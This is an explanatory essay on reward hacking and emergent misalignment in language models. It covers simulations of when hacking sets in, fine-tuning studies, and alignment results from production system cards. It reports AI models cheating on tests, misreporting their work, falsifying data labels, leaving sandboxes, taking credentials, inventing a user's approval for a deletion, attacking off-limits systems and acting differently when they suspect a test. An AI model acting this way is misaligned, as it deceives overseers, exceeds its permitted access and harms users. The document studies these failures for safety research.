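- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models on the same tasks and found much more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3.
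- *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training reliably raised the visible reward, but the hidden measure failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

These results extend the older findings to language models that write programs and act in simulated worlds. Models from different families can respond very differently to the same flawed reward.

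### When hacking takes over

Developers can often predict how much reward extra training will bring. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the average reward $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ with the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Early results predicted later ones closely. But the curve describes the reward that the developers measure. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the measured reward kept rising while the model's real performance collapsed, so a good forecast of the reward would have missed the problem.

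*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tried to predict hacking. The study recorded 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems and could exploit one of two flaws in the tests. It defined the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the answers were hacks.

A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem could make the onset much earlier or later, and it could also vary widely between runs with the same settings. A behaviour's starting frequency evidently explains only part of this timing, although the simple mathematical model from *Physics of RL* implies that a very rare behaviour grows slowly at first.

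Hacking began at an earlier step when the model generated more answers to each problem. Training can only reinforce a hack after the model has produced it. If one answer in 1,000 is a hack, 16 answers include at least one hack 1.6% of the time, while 64 answers include one 6.2% of the time. But generating 64 answers takes about four times as much compute as generating 16, so hacking that began at an earlier step didn't necessarily begin after less compute.

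Honest solutions compete with hacks for reinforcement. GRPO, the training method here, compares each answer's reward $q$ with the other rewards for the same problem and gives it a weight of

$$a = \frac{q - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is their average and $s$ their standard deviation. Suppose that passing earns 1 and failing earns 0. If a hack is the only one of 16 answers to pass, its weight is about 3.9. If eight honest answers also pass, its weight falls to about 0.9, and training reinforces the honest answers equally.

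This could explain why putting easy problems first often led to earlier hacking. The difficult problems are then grouped together later in training, when there are few honest solutions to compete with a hack. This explanation also fits *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which found less hacking when the whole training set was easier. Doubling that training from 400 to 800 steps didn't significantly change the hacking rate, so more compute doesn't always mean more hacking, at least once a model has settled into solving most problems honestly.

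Deng and colleagues built a simulator that ignores the network's parameters. For each problem, it keeps only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every step, it draws random answers from these probabilities and updates them, roughly according to

$$S_{t+1} \propto a_t S_t + b_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the list of probabilities at step $t$, $a_t$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the answers just drawn, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers estimated these effects from real training runs.

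They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight new training set-ups for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Running the real training five times and taking the median gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varied so much between runs. They also used the simulator to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real training, these delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking took over.

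For this kind of reward hacking, a simple probabilistic model can predict what reinforcement learning finds, but it uses the probabilities of behaviours during training rather than the prior mass of policies. It also needs example runs on the same set of problems and a reliable way to recognise a hack. If the detector missed a hack, it would count it as a correct answer or an ordinary failure, and the probabilistic model would not predict its spread.

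## Why fine-tuned language models become broadly misaligned

A language model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as tricking faulty tests, often also becomes hostile or deceptive on subjects the training didn't cover. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. A model that learned only the narrow fault would also fit the training data, so researchers can test which outcome a search tends to find, as they did with the two policies in the coin game.

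### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better guide.

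As controls, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes (recounted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code can't explain the effect without the context in which the model supplied them.

The effect varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code, and measured the effect as the difference in misalignment between the two. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so with both random seeds. Smaller models are more susceptible to other data than to insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) produced the effect in several models with 14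 to 32 billion parameters, using bad medical, financial and sports advice as well as insecure code.

### Training the narrow solution on purpose

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training finds the general fault in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They first checked that a narrow solution exists, by training a model to give bad medical advice while penalising any change in its behaviour on other subjects. In outline, they minimised

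$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, the KL divergence covers prompts about other subjects, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The result was a model that gave bad medical advice and answered other questions normally. Without the penalty, training on the same advice made the model misaligned in general. The network can therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

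Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in small additions to the model, such as LoRA adapters and single vectors added to its internal state. They made two measurements:

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes and recorded the loss on the medical data. At the same size, or *parameter norm*, the general solution had the lower loss.
- **Stability.** They disturbed each solution with random noise. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster.

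In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general direction had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that the direction had already become useful to the model during pretraining.

These measurements come close to comparing the prior mass of the two solutions. Suppose that a random search draws parameters from a bell curve of width $\sigma$ around the original model, as in the random perturbations of pretrained models. The chance of landing in a small region is roughly the density of the bell curve there times the region's volume. If the general solution lies at distance $r_G$ from the original model and occupies volume $V_G$, and the narrow one has $r_N$ and $V_N$, then

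$$\frac{p_G}{p_N} \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{r_N^2 - r_G^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cdot\frac{V_G}{V_N}.$$

A more efficient solution reaches a given loss with a smaller change to the parameters, so the efficiency measurement is evidence about the distances. The stability measurement is evidence about the volumes, because a solution that tolerates more noise fills a larger region. Modest differences in efficiency or stability can make one solution far more likely than the other. For example, if $r_G = 3\sigma$ and $r_N = 5\sigma$, the first factor is about 3,000. If the narrow region is also 5% thinner in each of 100 directions, the second factor is about 170, and the general solution is about half a million times more likely. These figures are invented, but researchers can measure the actual quantities.

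This measures a search's bias more directly than counting goals or estimating their length in bits, because it compares two real sets of parameters that both give bad medical advice, in the same network and on the same data. But it covers only the region around each solution that gradient descent found. There could be many other narrow solutions, and their combined volume might be much larger, just as the total volume of good image classifiers can be large when each local volume is small.

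The two solutions also have different training losses. If the general solution has a lower loss at every size that training reaches in practice, that difference can lead SGD to it even without any bias between solutions with equal loss. Guess and check with a strict loss threshold would then exclude the narrow solution altogether.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrow solutions by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the step size to push the search out of its current region. No run was meaningfully better aligned than another run with equal or lower training loss. This is consistent with low path dependence, although they note that all the runs may have ended in the same region, in which case the schedules barely tested it.

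Penalizing changes in a model's behaviour can also block useful learning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a KL penalty removed about 95% of emergent misalignment, but prevented models from learning difficult tasks whose logic differed from what they had already learned. Developers who want a narrow change therefore have to know which other behaviour should stay the same.

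### The narrow task comes first in time

The general fault doesn't necessarily appear earlier in training. Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of their models saved during fine-tuning. By the last copy without a significant rise in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-code task. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model they tested, reached that point by step 8 of 40. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the task is nearly learned. They couldn't inspect saved copies of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

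Part of the delay may come from the test, which treats a model as aligned until the difference is statistically significant, so a slow rise from the start would look like a late onset. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for an earlier sign in the first training step of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found at most a weak tendency towards general misalignment. A step on insecure code raised the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational request. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared, and a step on harmless chat raised the preference more than insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on educational code gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on insecure code.

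Late onset is compatible with Soligo and colleagues' comparison of finished solutions. Stopping early means accepting a lower training score, which many slightly altered models may reach, most of them still well behaved. Training may then favour the general solution for the last improvements in the score because it achieves them with a smaller change to the model. In the formula for best-of-N search, the misaligned share $m(x)$ would then rise towards the top of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell, which fits this explanation.

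### A character learned in pretraining

The general solution is efficient and stable, but this doesn't explain why the network can learn it so easily. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) attributes that ease to characters the model learned to imitate from its pretraining text.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features (2.1 million in this case), some of which people can interpret. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after GPT-4o had learned to give bad advice, and added each one to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment. Ten had strong effects. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding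 it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. It became broadly misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a worked example. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

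*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. But the loss of good behaviour does contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active after the fine-tuning, and that reactivating them can make a misaligned model behave well again.

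The persona account has a natural form in terms of probability. Treat fine-tuning as an inference about who wrote the answers, and suppose that the model starts with three candidates:

| Character | Prior probability | Chance of supplying flawed code without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | about 0.999 | 1% |
| Harmful in general | 0.001 | 50% |
| Harmful only when writing code | 0.000001 | 50% |

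Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of either harmful character against the helpful one by 50. After two examples, the generally harmful character is 2.5 times as likely as the helpful one. The two harmful characters predict the training data equally well, so the general one remains 1,000 times as likely as the narrow one after any number of examples. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, a helpful assistant would supply it as readily as a harmful one, so the examples provide no evidence of harm. This matches the result of Betley and colleagues' control experiment.

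In this account, the relevant prior mass belongs to characters, and pretraining text sets it, so developers might lower the mass of harmful characters by adding text about well-behaved AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this with four models that differed in their pretraining text. Extra text about aligned AI made models behave better before fine-tuning but gave them no meaningful resistance to emergent misalignment. A possible reason is that, according to the calculation, cutting the prior probability of general harm tenfold would delay the switch by less than one example out of 6,000. The ratio between the general and narrow characters would matter more, and text about good AI systems may not change it.

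Other evidence on pretraining is mixed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models and artificial tasks to control all the pretraining data. Including more misaligned data in pretraining hardly affected how far misalignment spread from an easy task. With a harder task, including more of this data increased the spread from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect on the task itself.

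Nadaf looked for the persona in the Qwen model before any fine-tuning. He ran the model on identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences lay largely in the same few directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning uses something already present in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault, so the experiment didn't produce a narrow solution like the one Soligo and colleagues found.

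Nadaf also tested whether the persona directions were flat, meaning that the model could move along them without affecting its loss. They were about seven times more sharply curved than random directions. Flatness therefore doesn't explain why general misalignment is easy to reach. A sharply curved direction can still be efficient, because a small movement along it changes the model's behaviour a lot.

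The calculation implies near certainty after a handful of examples, but GPT-4o still answered most questions normally after training on 6,000, and most open models showed no consistent effect. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the idea of selecting a persona doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. In its experiments, fine-tuned models expressed different personas in a coarser, more binary way.

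### How much depends on the data

Li and colleagues reject the persona account and argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They used each model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far test prompts lay from the average training prompt. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers calculated the correlations from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the answer to any single prompt is harder to predict.

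Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Some of the difference in misalignment between insecure code and bad advice in earlier experiments may therefore come from how closely the training data resembled the test questions, which mostly ask for advice or opinions.

They also tested an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that different harmful datasets push a model in nearly the same internal direction. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, about what two random directions would give. Subtracting the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers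 from 4.5% to 1.3%, while subtracting the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

This counts against a single direction that serves every dataset, but less clearly against personas. Li and colleagues found no similar link with distance in models that they had told to be evil rather than fine-tuned. The correlations for the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so the comparison isn't very stable. A model could also have learned a character that it adopts only in some contexts.

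Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that fine-tuned models can pass standard tests but give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles their training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. Under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in the standard test, but 22.3% were when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template.

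The three-character example predicts this switch. A generally harmful character should be worse at predicting helpful conversation than one that is harmful only with code. If it gives each helpful example 10% less probability, about 66 such examples cancel its 1,000-to-1 advantage, and a few hundred make the character that is harmful only with code almost certain. Adding good data then selects a policy that passes ordinary tests but is still harmful with code. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 benign examples fully suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger it with code-related prompts after 10,000 benign examples.

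The same doubt applies to any narrow solution, because researchers can confirm that it is narrow only on the prompts they try. It also complicates the use of prior mass, because "general" and "narrow" are two points on a range of policies that misbehave in different sets of situations. Each dataset rules out a different part of that range, so a ratio of their prior mass measured with medical advice can't be carried over to code. Describing the fault in words wouldn't be enough to estimate the ratio either, since rewriting the same content in another format halved the effect.

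Real data can also produce this effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The lowest-rated answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the highest-rated ones did so to a smaller extent. Some of the change may therefore be a general side effect of fine-tuning, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the results for secure code.

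### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

Researchers chose the faults in all these datasets. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied a fault that reinforcement learning produces by itself. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before any test could fail. They put this information either in the model's prompt or in invented documents added to its training text. They then trained the model on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and that allowed these tricks.

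The model learned to cheat and became misaligned on unrelated tests. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage safety research. Standard alignment training afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that it remained misaligned when carrying out tasks as an agent. This is the pattern Dubiński and colleagues found, with the type of task as the trigger.

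Three measures did work: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and changing how the training prompt described the cheating. The third, *inoculation prompting*, adds a statement to the prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misalignment did not spread. It was rewarded for the same kind of cheating with or without the statement, so the cheating and the reward can't explain the wider misalignment without the context the prompt provides. In the persona account, a helpful assistant might well cheat if the developers allow it, so the cheating is no longer evidence of a harmful character.

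In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results by training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but models that cheated under an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

They then tried to give the model the same framing in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, and removed the inoculation prompt. The model now described reward hacking favourably and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the model trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that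 Anthropic had eliminated the effect with documents of this kind, so the result may depend on the model or the documents.

When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. They conclude that overriding an existing association is harder than adding a new one. These results are a problem for estimating a policy's prior mass by questioning the model, because the model's stated opinion of cheating changed but how it generalised from cheating did not improve.

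Two other attempts at replication had less success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but only some became misaligned, and mainly on one or two tests. Among the models trained on documents alone, the most affected one framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. Inoculation prompts had no clear benefit.

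Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misalignment. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks and let the models discover reward hacks on their own. Both models learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. Even telling the models during training that cheating was evil didn't make them broadly misaligned. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since fine-tuning them on example answers produced it.

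Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. If so, the policy "uses these tricks on coding tasks" would have more prior mass than "harmful in general", the reverse of what Soligo and colleagues found for medical advice. The results may differ from those of other experiments because the invented documents in those experiments had taught the models to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Another possible reason is that open models connect cheating with immorality less strongly than Anthropic's models do.

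Golechha and colleagues expect a wider variety of tricks to increase misalignment, because a model can memorise three tricks but has more reason to learn a general tendency to cheat when there are many. Yudelson and Ivanov consider the opposite possibility, that a model trained on varied tricks learns a larger set of techniques, while repeating a few tricks gives it a single identity as a cheat. Their tasks were more varied than those of Golechha and colleagues and produced less misalignment, but they also used different training and no documents. Training copies of one model on 3, 30 or 300 tricks, with several seeds for each and everything else fixed, would test the two possibilities directly. Researchers could also use a KL penalty to keep a model's cheating narrow, as Soligo and colleagues did for medical advice, and compare its efficiency and stability with those of a model whose misalignment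 had spread.

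## What production models show

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic and OpenAI now repeat some tests on successive models, so readers can see whether cheating, deception and unrequested actions are becoming more or less common.

Cheating by AI models was already easy to find in mid-2025. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they knew users wouldn't want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked.

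### Cheating that training rewarded

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often cheating earned reward during training, which outsiders rarely see. Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check episodes sampled from the whole training run for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and to judge whether those attempts earned reward. In a large family of coding tasks, rewarded cheating occurred in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes for the earlier models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and in about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Attempts were far more common, occurring in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks that recent models shared.

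Another classifier checked for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On shared tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

A rate of 0.06% still means 600 rewarded hacks in a million episodes. The classifier may also miss hacks that an older model doesn't recognise.

A small share of the computer-use training tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, so training rewarded guessing one. Anthropic then tested its models on tasks whose training versions didn't have this fault. Every production Claude model tried to guess credentials in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 did something more serious in about 20% of its trials. Because the earlier models also guessed every time, the test can't show how much the faulty tasks in Mythos 5.1's training contributed to its guessing.

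An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic removed them from later runs. The faults had gone unnoticed partly because Anthropic had checked the tasks with less capable models, which couldn't find some of the hacks. Similarly, only the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation found the hack.

### The same tests on successive models

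Anthropic also tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be solved without leaving it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

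OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to work around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
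| Caused a misaligned outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke failures, so their failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The last test comes closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a difference too large to be chance. The improvement was smaller than in the tests designed to provoke failures, and Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages.

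Outside testers found both improvement and remaining problems. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave the models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard security challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In OpenAI's own test of a similar situation, the rate was zero. A model that passes one test may therefore still fail a closely related one.

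Anthropic runs a broad audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. It reported that Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on this audit, and Mythos 5.1, which came later, did slightly worse. In monitored use inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of completions from either model involved attempts to get round restrictions. In one of these, a check required the user's approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving approval.

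Differences between developers are much larger than most of these changes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios in late 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models differ in size and purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. But the wide range makes it hard to argue that current methods lead to any particular rate of cheating.

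### Incidents that internal tests missed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's case, in July, involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise that AISI ran with Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off.

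External evaluators, rather than Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught the publicly disclosed incidents involving its models. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. The same document reported the lowest rate of rewarded cheating so far. Anthropic has since said that finding the most concerning behaviours before release is still difficult, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

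### How people read the record

OpenAI calls Astra a significant step forward in alignment and treats the lower rates as some evidence that good behaviour generalises, partly because it built several of the tests after training finished. More capable models should be better at finding hacks, yet the newer models in these series mostly cheat less. Most of the misbehaviour looks like excessive eagerness to finish the user's task. Neither company reports finding a model that pursued a long-term plan of its own in real use. This is mild evidence against schemers, though a competent schemer would try to hide such a plan.

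In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is still low, but he worries about how Anthropic argues for this. Each assessment starts from the previous model's and considers only what has changed, so a series of small changes could undermine the original argument without any one of them seeming important.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also considers current models low-risk, but he personally puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. These views are compatible because his extinction estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

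Paul Christiano is more alarmed. Forbes Australia reported that he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

In more than half of the long coding episodes at the start of its reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader that its instructions hadn't mentioned. In the mathematical model from *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward grows very slowly when it starts out rare, but Mythos 5.1's thoughts about grading were already common. However, they hardly became more frequent during training, and Anthropic thinks that most of these episodes involved no attempt to exploit the grader.

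A model can misbehave less often and still pose more risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview, an earlier model, its best-aligned so far but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment risk. If failures become half as common but each does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by 50%.

### When a model suspects a test

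Newer models are more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema collects figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity for signs that this suspicion shaped a choice. The investigator found such signs in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how, or how much, the suspicion changes behaviour.

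A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate $r$. If it suspects a share $s$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$r(1-s).$$

Mythos 5.2 had a rate of 3.1% in the sandbox test. If it suspected that 43% of those scenarios were tests, as in the audits, its rate in the others would be 5.4%, far below the 21% measured for Mythos 5.1. For suspicion alone to explain the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 would have had to suspect about 85% of the scenarios, even if Mythos 5.1 had suspected none. That isn't impossible, because a weakened sandbox with an unsolvable task may look more like a test than the average audit does.

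OpenAI used simulated coding work to check whether Astra behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched. Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being watched in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This counts against the idea that Astra's good behaviour depends on being watched, but it can't rule out suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Apollo found even more suspicion in its own tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour there weren't substantial evidence either way.

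Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI noted that Astra may have attacked outside targets because it had correctly worked out that they were simulated. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting, so a model that believes its targets are simulated could still attack real ones.

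### Release as another round of selection

The public record mostly describes models that companies decided to release. Outsiders learn about unreleased versions only when a developer chooses to describe them or give testers access. The worst behaviour Transformer describes came from early versions of Mythos Preview, and the final version seems to have behaved better. OpenAI now requires a model to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use it widely.

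Choosing the version with the best test results makes the published figures look better even if the model's behavior hasn't improved. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all of which misbehave in 3% of situations, and tests each one in 500 scenarios. The average version fails 15 times, but the luckiest of the ten typically fails only about nine times. If the developer releases that version, it will publish a rate of about 1.8%. Testing the same version on new scenarios would give an estimate of about 3%.

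Developers select among capability scores in a similar way. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's published scores for Astra are the highest at any effort setting. Models have also learned to do this. In an example from hugobowne's *Reward Hacking*, an Anthropic model kept rerunning the same code to get a favorable measurement by chance.

Discarding failed runs has a more serious effect when some misaligned models pass every test. Let $v$ be the share of training runs that produce a model whose misalignment the tests detect, and $h$ the share that produce a misaligned model that passes. If aligned models always pass and the developer keeps training until a model passes, the chance that the released model is misaligned is

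$$\frac{h}{1-v}.$$

Suppose 1% of training runs at each of two companies produce a misaligned model that passes the company's tests. At the first company, all the other models are aligned, so the released model has a 1% chance of being misaligned. At the second, another 90% of the models are misaligned but fail the tests. Only 10% of its models pass, and a tenth of those are misaligned, so the chance is 10%. Discarding the failed models was still worthwhile, since 91% of the second company's runs produced misaligned models. But both companies can publish equally good test results, and an outsider who doesn't know how many models each one discarded can't tell which company's model is riskier.

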